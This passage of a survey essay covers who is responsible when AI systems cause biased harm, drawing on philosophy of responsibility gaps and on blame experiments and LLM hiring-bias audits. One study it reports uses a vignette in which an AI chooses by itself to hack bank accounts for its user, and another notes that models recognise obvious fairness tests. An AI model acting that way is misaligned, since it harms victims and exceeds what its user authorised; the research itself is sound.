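Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, reply that the choice of a level of abstraction is not neutral. A program may seem to act independently from a user's point of view, but a description that includes its designers and the organisation running it shows people making decisions throughout. Johnson and Miller argue that, for questions of responsibility, we should describe computer systems in ways that keep them tethered to the humans who create and deploy them. Their argument is about which description to use, so it would not prove that a future machine lacked moral agency. It does explain why it is a mistake for a hospital to say that "the algorithm" turned a patient down, since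 that description leaves out the people who designed the system and put it to use.

Brey takes the middle position that technologies are not moral agents but still play important moral roles in the networks of people and things they belong to. On this view, an investigator can examine how the score contributed to the harm without having to decide whether it was to blame.

### If a system were a moral agent

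Even if an AI system became a moral agent, the people who built and used it would not automatically be free of blame. If a manager tells a recruiter to reject women and the recruiter does so, both deserve blame. A manager who gives no such order but keeps using a recruiter with a known record of discrimination also does wrong. The same would apply to a developer who trained an AI recruiter badly, or an employer who ignored complaints about it.

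Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, similarly hold designers responsible. They picture an agent's program as a table that determines its behaviour. If the agent cannot modify the table, they argue, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer would keep strong moral responsibility even if the agent could rewrite the whole table and met Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

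If machines were moral agents, their developers could still be less to blame for some harms. An employer is less to blame for an employee's misconduct if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully and had no warning. A developer might have a similar excuse if a machine freely chose to do something that nobody could have predicted, though the developer could still have to compensate the victim and prevent a repeat. If no machine is a moral agent, the developer can't point to another wrongdoer, which leads some philosophers to argue that nobody is responsible for certain harms.

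### Whom people blame in experiments

When psychologists ask people about harm involving machines, many blame the machines. This doesn't show that the machines deserve blame, since people can be mistaken. But people's attitudes affect what victims demand, how juries decide and whether companies feel pressure to change.

In the 2021 study by Lima and colleagues, participants in the United States read about bail decisions based on the records of real defendants in Florida. Each participant read eight cases, four involving a human and four involving an AI program. The human or program advised a judge in the first experiment (200 people) and made the decision itself in the second (194 people). Participants gave humans and programs similar ratings for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation, and the ratings for blame and compensation were low. They rated humans at least 0.2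 points higher on a seven-point scale for responsibility for the task itself, including the obligation to see that it was done properly. Participants were not asked about the program's developer.

People may react less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than to discrimination by a human. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about hiring. In one, 770 Americans read about a company where the first screening of applications gave women lower ratings than men. Half read that a human had done the screening, and half that an algorithm had. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the algorithm. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers, was 0.42. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

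The difference seemed to arise because participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. In another study of 783 people, participants were more outraged when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly than from an egalitarian one (*d* = 0.79). They were about as outraged at the sexist company's algorithm as at a human. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between human and algorithm, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the result.

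It is less clear that using an algorithm protects the company. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at the company after the discrimination came to light. The scores were 65 for a company using an algorithm and 60 for one using a human, which was not a statistically significant difference. People had started out more annoyed at the company with the algorithm because it used one. In a separate study of 211 people, participants judged the company slightly less harshly if an algorithm had discriminated, and in another they were less likely to find it legally liable. The finding about prejudice is not settled either. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result from four studies with 1,252 people in total. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had committed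 the same discriminatory act.

How much the AI decides for itself also affects how much people blame it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told roughly 160 people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user were each to blame. The table gives effect sizes for the difference between the two ratings.

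| What the user and the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| User told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Users received much less blame when the AI chose the method, but this doesn't show that the AI absorbed their blame, because a user who only asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a theft. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story in a further experiment, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they didn't see the AI as less of a cause.

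*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) addresses more directly whether blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on people. Its three experiments had 1,153 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an AI system that rejected a woman called Taylor for a job. In the other two, a hospital's system classed Taylor as a non-critical patient, and Taylor either got treatment after a long wait or died. Some participants read that the system had explained its decision by referring to Taylor's sex or, in some versions of the last experiment, race.

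These discriminatory explanations increased blame for the developer in all three experiments, accounting for 17%, 6% and 7% of the variation in people's ratings after setting aside the other factors tested. They had a smaller effect on blame for the hospital or employer using the system, and little or no effect on blame for the AI. Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. People seem to have linked the unfairness to the developer and the severity of the harm to the organization that chose to rely on the system.

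Participants explained why they did or didn't blame the AI, and the researchers compared ratings across 993 of these explanations. People who stressed the machine's own role blamed it 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale, while blaming the developer 0.3 points more and the user about the same. This suggests that people can blame a machine without excusing the humans involved. But people who stressed that humans had programmed the system blamed the AI a point less and the developer half a point more, which looks more like shifting blame from the machine to the developer. Across the three experiments combined, people whose explanations didn't mention the developer or user tended to blame those humans somewhat less. These comparisons don't show cause and effect, because participants chose their own explanations.

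Outside such scenarios, people do not always blame the company first. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, many participants held the company responsible, but some blamed users for trusting the chatbot blindly. Some also thought that disclaimers made the company's accountability less clear.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people who blame an AI respond when they are no longer allowed to. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a scam using a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan. The jurors first divided the fault by percentage between the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of jurors assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the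 fault again without it.

When jurors could no longer blame the AI, they did not always shift its share of the blame to the deploying company. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Jurors had to reassign the AI's percentage once it was off the list, so the experiment can't show that blaming a machine normally reduces blame for humans. None of the four cases involved bias, but if jurors reasoned in the same way about a biased system, ruling out the machine could leave some of its blame with the person it had harmed.

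## The argument that nobody is responsible

If it makes no sense to blame a biased system, the natural next step is to look for a person to blame instead. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, there may be no such person. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, though nobody meets the conditions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

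1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough about how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns will produce some outputs that no human being could sufficiently control or predict.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that those outputs do.

Matthias says little about the third premise, which most philosophers accept for present systems. Nearly all of the paper defends the second.

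Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and in this way passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Most people know how candles behave without a manual, so someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. A technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars has to wait 20 minutes for each radio signal to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

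According to Matthias, learning machines will make cases like the last one much more common. One example is an office tower lift that adapts to its passengers' movements by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he or she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible figure, but it could not have predicted this delay. It also could not remove all such mistakes, because the lift learns by making them. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer and unrealistic to give up such machines.

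Matthias does add that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. Someone can therefore be responsible for releasing a system without being responsible for each thing it does, and this distinction matters when the harm is bias.

### The problem of many hands

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle, the problem of many hands. Groups of designers, engineers, programmers and managers make most software. When it causes harm, many people have contributed, and perhaps none of them had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame individually. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that tracing the causes of a computer-related accident usually leads in many directions.

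Either problem can occur without the other. A programmer working alone could build Matthias's lift and still be unable to predict what it would do. A government department could write a benefits program with fixed rules, in which one team writes the rules on income, another writes the rules on proof of address, and together the rules exclude most refugees. The program doesn't learn, and anyone who read all of the code could work out what it would do, but nobody has read all of it.

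The remedies differ too. The department could have one official check how the rules work together, because the necessary knowledge exists but is scattered. Appointing an official would not help the lone programmer, because nobody has the missing knowledge.

Large AI systems can have both problems, and it is not always clear which one causes a gap. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that gaps come from the way people and organisations delegate tasks, not from complexity. If this is right, better organisation could close many of the gaps that Matthias attributes to learning. The paper's evidence includes early automata and legendary figures such as the Golem, whose failures it puts down to unclear or conflicting human instructions. But none of these learned from data, so they can't rule out that learning adds a problem of its own.

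### Control and knowledge when the harm is bias

The premise is also most plausible as a condition for blame. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a person can owe compensation for something they neither controlled nor foresaw, like the father whose child broke the teapot. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that separates five possible responsibility gaps. Three concern past harm, for which there may be nobody to account publicly, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation. The other two concern the future, when there may be nobody with a duty to make the machine safer and nobody who tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility for it. A lack of control could leave nobody to blame without creating the other four gaps.

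The second premise is well supported as a claim about single outputs. Berber and Srećković (2023) point out in *When something goes wrong* that engineers set up the training process but don't directly control what a model learns from it. Information can take roughly 100 million paths through a neural network, a type of model made of many connected units. Training on the same data in a different order can produce a model that behaves differently. Some models can even give different outputs for the same input, so two identical parole applications might get different predictions. An engineer with full access to such a system could not predict how it would treat one applicant.

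Bias is usually a pattern across many outputs, and a developer can know about a pattern without being able to predict any single case. Rickman could not have predicted the exact wording of a summary, but found the difference between men and women by comparing many summaries. Similarly, a car manufacturer that knows 3% of its brakes will fail is to blame if it sells the cars, even though it doesn't know which drivers will crash.

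Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance is no guarantee against errors. This is reasonable for the executive, whose complaint is about one delay, but much less convincing for bias, where the complaint is about the statistics. If the lift regularly kept wheelchair users waiting longer than everyone else, the manufacturer could discover this by timing a few hundred journeys, so it could not excuse itself by saying that each delay was unpredictable.

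To find a difference in error rates between groups before release, the developer has to check each group separately, because the overall rate can hide it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) discusses the idea that a diagnostic tool might meet an accepted standard if it is wrong about only 2.5% of patients. Suppose that a tool is wrong about 2% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and about 7% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is still 2.5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 7%).

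Systems that go on learning after release are harder to test, since test results may soon be out of date. Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that works faster than they do or has more information. This is a good reason to doubt that a person could check every decision as it happens. But a hospital can still compare last month's decisions for Black and white patients, and stop the system if they have diverged.

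Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, are more pessimistic about what developers can foresee. Training a neural network starts from random settings, uses random batches of data and ends at one of a huge number of possible models. They argue that nobody can therefore separate the network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so its developers must be responsible for all of them or none. They say the same of human actions, because brains are even harder to inspect than neural networks. They conclude that neural networks create no new responsibility gap, and that the problem is the usual idea of responsibility.

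The conclusion that nobody is responsible depends on a strict definition of "foreseeable", under which an event counts only if most people would think it highly probable. By that standard a drunk driver could not foresee a crash, since most drunk drivers get home without one, yet we still blame those who crash. We normally expect people to guard against serious risks as well as likely outcomes. A developer who knows that similar systems have been biased against women can foresee the same risk in a new system, without sorting all its outputs into two categories.

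### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment it crashes. We still blame the driver, because they chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing". *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) explains how tracing threatens the argument that nobody is responsible. Even if nobody controls a particular output, somebody decided to build, release or use the system, and may be responsible for what followed.

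According to Lang and colleagues, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the result. If a hospital uses a program to run a lottery for scarce treatment, he thinks its staff are as responsible for who gets treated as if they had chosen patients by throwing darts at a board.

However, tracing lets us blame someone only if their earlier choice was a bad one. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. A driver who has had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem is blameless. We can trace the accident back to the decision to drive, but there was nothing wrong with that decision.

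Lang and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system is confident that it is benign, and the system has a better record than the radiologist, who has disagreed with it before and been wrong. The radiologist defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies. Tracing responsibility for the death leads back to the decision to defer, which most people would have advised the radiologist to make.

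Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an expert. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias says that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm, having done the best that was possible. But the programmers knew there would be false alarms and chose to accept them, so they seem to be responsible for that choice, though they had a good reason for it. If most of the false alarms affected one ethnic group, the programmers would need a further reason for accepting them, and they might not have one.

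### What kind of bias would leave a gap

According to Søgaard and Stamatiou, the philosopher Peter Königs holds that responsibility gaps arise only when the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. A company that releases a hiring tool without testing it may do a great deal of harm, but it doesn't create a gap, because the company is to blame.

A real gap might arise when a tool causes harm although neither its developer nor the council using it was careless. For example, the developer of a tool for summarising care notes tests it for differences by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, corrects those it finds, and tells councils which groups were too small to test. A council then runs its own trial and finds no problem. After a year, a social worker notices that the tool understates the needs of deaf women whose relatives interpret for them. Their notes contain phrases such as "her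 son reports that she has trouble with the stairs", and the tool tends to leave out anything reported second-hand. Only four such women were in the test data. Several women have had too little care during that year.

The developer could not have ruled this out just by testing more groups. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and many of these groups would contain hardly anyone. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By this standard, about 50 of the 1,024 groups would seem to get different treatment even from a fair system. Developers have to decide which groups to examine most closely, and even a sensible choice can miss one that the system treats unfairly.

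This gap would cover only the time before the social worker's discovery. Once the developer and the council know about the problem, they are to blame if they ignore it. The gap would also apply only to blame. The council can reassess the women's needs and make up for the lost care, whether or not anyone did wrong.

### Doubts about whether the gap matters

Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap to fill. In Danaher's summary of the argument, if we can trace a harm to a human being, that person is responsible, so there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then nobody is a suitable target and it is a mistake to demand one. Tigard also points out that people often can't explain their own decisions, for example when they have unconscious biases, but we still ask them to answer for those decisions.

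The second possibility seems to describe a gap instead of getting rid of it. Munch and colleagues use Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which there is a gap when something that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing would have been. The case of the deaf women fits if a social worker who consistently left out the same information would have been at fault. Tigard may be right that it is pointless to look for a culprit in such a case, but the women have still lost a person they could have blamed because the council moved from people to software.

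Munch and colleagues list Königs among those who question whether responsibility gaps are possible, but Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reads Königs as accepting that gaps exist and thinking them harmless. One worry is that the public will lose faith in the law if it can't punish anyone for a serious harm. According to Gogoshin, Königs replies that the law can still impose sanctions to prevent future harm, and that these can satisfy the public's desire for justice. For example, a fine might make developers more careful even if nobody deserves to suffer.

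The problem with this reply is that the people involved in a genuine gap were already careful. Fining the developer in the deaf women's case might encourage even more testing, but it would punish a company that had done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Many people would find this unfair, and the women might not see it as justice. A duty to compensate them would be easier to defend, because it doesn't imply that the developer did wrong.

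Gogoshin doubts that losing blame would matter much. On this view, responsibility gaps do arise, but they are not unique to AI, and the practice of blaming people was already flawed before AI. Its main benefits, such as encouraging people to behave responsibly, are available in other ways. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) similarly argues that AI need not create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Yet Gogoshin also describes theories on which blame communicates a demand for respect. People who have suffered discrimination often want someone to acknowledge that they deserved better, which a well-designed incentive for developers does not do.

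### Answering for harm without being at fault

Several philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame, but think that somebody still owes the victim something. Pelin Kasar (2025) treats these harms as unintentional actions. Someone who knocks over a friend's vase by accident may not even have been careless, but would still normally explain what happened, apologise and offer to pay. Similarly, a developer or council could have a duty to explain, apologise or compensate when its system turns out to be biased.

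The comparison works only if the harm is somebody's action. It is obvious who knocked over the vase, but much less obvious that a biased summary is the developer's unintentional action rather than the council's or nobody's. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could object that the analogy assumes the connection between person and harm that the machine has broken.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) offers a way to make the connection. He understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to give their reasons for what they did. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so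 this driver has to answer to the child's family, even if he can only say that he took every precaution and could not have stopped in time.

Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they have reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. The driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing includes facing the child's parents and answering their questions. It would be disrespectful for him to walk away saying that the accident had nothing to do with him.

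With AI, many people may satisfy both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. Kiener concludes that AI creates an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap, and that the challenge is dealing with so much of it in practice. In the case of the deaf women, the developer and the council would both owe them an explanation.

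David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect anything about his judgment, and Kiener admits that his own argument is not conclusive. Even if Kiener is right, the original gap may remain, because Matthias was asking whom we could justly blame, while Kiener shows that we could justly ask many people for an explanation. A victim might get an explanation from each of ten organisations and still find that nobody was at fault.

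Lang and colleagues think the people involved should go further and voluntarily take responsibility. They draw on Kiener's 2022 argument that people can make themselves responsible by saying something like "it was my fault". They apply this to medical systems whose workings nobody can interpret and divide the responsibility between two groups.

| Gap | What is missing | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
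| Anticipatory | Someone to foresee where the tool will go wrong and prevent harm | Programmers and their company |
| Explanatory | Someone to tell patients how the tool reached its recommendation | Hospital and its staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Someone to answer for harm that has already happened | Hospital and its staff |
| Corrective | Someone to stop the same error from happening again | Programmers and their company |

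Lang and colleagues don't think anyone would deserve blame for refusing, but they think refusing would be wrong, because the company and the hospital chose a tool they knew would make some errors nobody could explain. They accept that this puts a doctor in a hard position, since the doctor may have a duty to rely on the more accurate tool and then has to answer for its mistakes. They reply that sharing the burden makes it lighter, and that everyone knew about the risk beforehand.

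This reply helps the doctor more than the patient. If nobody can be blamed for refusing responsibility, a company with expensive lawyers has little reason to accept it, and a patient whose hospital and developer both refuse still has nobody who accepts responsibility for the harm. A legal duty to pay would protect the patient better, but then nobody would be taking responsibility voluntarily.

The corrective gap may also be smaller for bias than Lang and colleagues suggest. They argue that when nobody can interpret a system, nobody can find out why it misdiagnosed a particular patient or instruct it not to repeat the mistake. But developers can often reduce a biased pattern without explaining any single output. For instance, changing what the hospital score was trained to predict greatly reduced its disparity.

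### Whether a gap could be a good thing

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, meaning that any option sacrifices one moral duty to another. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, for example, will fail one of them. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the result. Passing the decision to another person only moves the burden, but a machine feels no guilt. Delegating the decision to a machine could therefore reduce the total burden, provided that we don't then insist on holding a human responsible.

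The argument has limited use for bias, because most biased decisions are not tragic. No competing duty required the hospital score to underestimate how ill Black patients were. The closest thing to a tragic choice is the conflict between fairness measures in tools such as COMPAS, where any cut-off will leave one group with a complaint. But people make that choice when they design the tool and set its cut-offs. Using the tool doesn't spare them the decision, and may make it harder by applying it to thousands of people at once.

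Munch and colleagues give a broader argument that doesn't depend on tragic choices. They think it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, both in itself and because it can lead to punishment and guilt. Suppose Anna and Dora are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who fought back in self-defence, and nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. Anna's parents still have reason to hope it was not Anna. If Munch and colleagues are right, a government choosing between officials and an AI system to process benefit claims has one reason to choose the system even if both would make the same mistakes, because no official would be responsible for wrongly refusing someone. Other reasons could outweigh this one.

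One reply is that automation also takes away people's chances to do good. Munch and colleagues answer that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. If every correct decision about a job applicant adds 10 points and every wrong one subtracts 10, a recruiter who gets two decisions right scores 20, and so does one who gets three right but rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. Most people would rather be the first recruiter, which suggests that the good and bad decisions don't simply cancel out.

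Munch and colleagues also apply their view to bias. In their example, Smith and Jones are recruiters who reject Black applicants because of their race. Smith enjoys it, and Jones does it out of habit. The paper argues that if the company can't replace them with other people, it should replace them with an AI system, and that this would be better even for Smith and Jones, because they would stop doing wrong.

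We cannot easily tell how much the gap contributes to this conclusion, because the most obvious reason to replace Smith and Jones is to give Black applicants a fair chance. To isolate the value of the gap, we have to imagine a system that rejects exactly the same applicants, which could easily happen if the company trained it on Smith and Jones's past decisions. The applicants would then be no better off, and they would have lost the two people they could have blamed. There also might not be a gap at all, because a company that knowingly copied the decisions of two racists would be to blame for the result.

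## The company that builds the system

If a responsibility gap arises only when nobody was careless or malicious, we have to look at how each party behaved before we can say that there is one. We start with the developer because it makes most of the decisions about how a system works. The four main grounds for holding it responsible are that it controls the design, has access to evidence of bias, profits from the system, and can prevent harm or pay for it.

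### Four grounds for responsibility

The developer decides what a system predicts, what data it learns from and which tests it must pass before release. This control is one of the two conditions for blame, so it supports blaming the developer for a bad design choice. It also supports giving the developer forward-looking responsibility, because whoever controls the design can correct it.

Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, argues that control can be a moral problem even when nobody abuses it. Someone who applies for a loan depends on the bank and on the developer of its scoring system, so both have power over the applicant. Maas calls this domination if nobody can hold them to account for how they use that power. A benevolent dictator's rule is wrong for the same reason. Maas therefore recommends outside audits and systems whose decisions people can contest. The argument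 applies more directly to the bank than to the developer, since the bank could buy a different system. But if most banks use the same system, an applicant can't avoid it by going elsewhere, and the developer has much more power.

Access to evidence matters because knowledge is the other condition for blame. A developer that sells a biased system is to blame for the harm if it knew about the bias or could easily have found out.

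A company's profit from a system is mainly a reason to hold it liable, even if it was careful. It seems unfair for the company to keep the income while other people bear the harm. But profit doesn't show that anyone did wrong. A charity that gives away a badly tested hiring tool may deserve more blame than a company that sells a well-tested one. Profit isn't enough for liability either, because the developer's landlord also profits from its success. Profit is a reason to make a company pay only if it played a significant part in causing the harm.

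A developer's ability to prevent harm, which the maker of the hospital score had, is a reason to give it forward-looking responsibility. Its ability to pay is a reason to make it liable, since it can buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers, while a rejected job applicant bears the whole loss alone. Neither ability is evidence of fault. A developer may also have one without the other, as when a small start-up has complete control over a biased system but no money to compensate anyone.

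### What the developer can see

Suppose a company sells a hiring screen to thousands of employers. The screen passes 20% of women, while a fair screen would pass 22%. The table compares the effect at one employer with the effect across all of them. The last row gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of women who pass a fair screen typically varies from its average by chance.

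| | One employer | All employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women who apply | 50 | 500,000 |
| Expected to pass a fair screen | 11 | 110,000 |
| Expected to pass this screen | 10 | 100,000 |
| Shortfall | 1 | 10,000 |
| Typical variation from chance | about 3 | about 300 |

The employer can't see the problem in its own results, because even a fair screen would pass 10 or fewer of the 50 women more than 40% of the time. Across all employers, the shortfall is more than 30 times the typical variation, so chance can't explain it.

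In reality, nobody knows in advance that a fair screen would pass 22% of women. Suppose equally qualified men pass at that rate. Someone would have to compare about 6,500 women with 6,500 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. Few employers have that many applicants for similar jobs.

The developer may not have the records to make this comparison, because employers may keep them and the software may not record applicants' sex. But the developer can still submit thousands of CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Employers could do this too, but it would be wasteful for thousands of them to repeat an expensive test when the developer could run it once and tell them all the result.

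### Culpable ignorance

The company in this example might not know about the missing 10,000 women, because nobody there has looked. Whether this excuses the company depends on whether its ignorance is culpable, meaning that the company is to blame for not knowing. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) retells a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain may not have known there were rocks ahead, but it was his job to watch for them and he chose to drink.

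A developer can be more or less to blame for not knowing that its system is biased. Hiring software is well known to be at risk of bias against women, so a developer that checks only overall accuracy is to blame for its ignorance, because it had good reason to run an easy check for that bias. A developer that forbids its analysts to compare results for men and women, because it fears what they would find, is more to blame. The developer in the case of the deaf women was not to blame, because it had tested its tool carefully and the problem it missed was rare.

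Some philosophers think that people are culpable for their ignorance only if it results from a choice they knew was wrong. On this view, a developer that checked only overall accuracy would be blameless if it never occurred to anyone there that another check was needed. This is hard to accept, because it would also excuse a surgeon who had never thought about washing their hands. A company also has less excuse than a person for failing to think of something, since it can assign someone to think about it.

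### Tests of recent language models

How much a developer ought to know also depends on what tests can detect. Researchers often test language models for hiring bias the way economists test employers, by submitting applications that are identical except for the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to phone interviews for real American jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name.

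GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, invited white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. In a similar test, it favoured men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or sex.

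The racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo was about as large as the gap in the hiring-screen example, and a small customer would have found it just as hard to detect. The model invited only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. An employer who tested 50 pairs would, on average, see the model invite only the white candidate about twice and only the Black candidate about once.

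Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap changed direction because developers changed how they train models to behave. They did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. If they are right, developers can influence this kind of bias but may overcorrect, producing a screen that favours women and is unfair to men.

A model can also pass a simple test and then fail in more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs to assess, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details,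 the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the bias. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find the directions in which the averages differed. When a model made hiring decisions, they shifted each candidate's numbers to the midpoint along those directions. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1, and the models lost little of their general ability. Anyone can edit an open model this way, but only the developer has the access needed to edit a closed one.

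More recent models have done well in a demanding test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 40,726 requests to test how five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed fictional job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking at least as much as race or sex seemed to. The study was large enough to rule out all but a very small racial penalty when models ranked job applicants, but it could have missed larger penalties in lending and medicine.

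The design of a test can affect its result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to assess requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. They also divided $10,000 between several applicants. The gap between racial groups was $36 when only the names differed, and $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

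Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending or medicine. But when they asked models what an obvious test request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Developers who rely on obvious tests may therefore learn little about how their models treat real applicants.

The result can also depend on which output researchers examine. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by between 1% and 2.8%. But the models' job recommendations leaned only slightly more towards management for men, so a developer that checked only those would have seen little wrong. Part of the salary gap came from wording, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic"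 in the female versions. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of names, titles and pronouns, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

### Four common excuses

Developers sometimes say that a biased system merely reflects the world. This is a good excuse if the difference it reflects is real and relevant to the decision. A screen for nursing jobs will pass more women than men if more women have nursing licences, and the developer is not to blame for that. But if a screen gives women lower scores because past managers were prejudiced, the excuse only explains where the bias came from, and the developer still chose to sell a system that repeats it.

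Another excuse is that the harm was unforeseeable. One of Matthias's examples is a robotic toy that learns to move around a new home and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues reply that the manufacturer still has to explain why it sold a toy big and mobile enough to knock over a toddler, especially if it hadn't tested the toy properly. The same reply applies to an untested hiring screen, since bias is a foreseeable risk even when individual rejections can't be foreseen.

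A developer may also blame its customers for misusing the product. An employer that tells a hiring screen to reject women deserves most of the blame. But the prompts that caused bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments described the employer's culture and asked for only the best candidates. Employers often do both, so a company that sells a hiring tool can't call this misuse. The excuse is more convincing if the developer has told customers which uses it tested and which it advises against.

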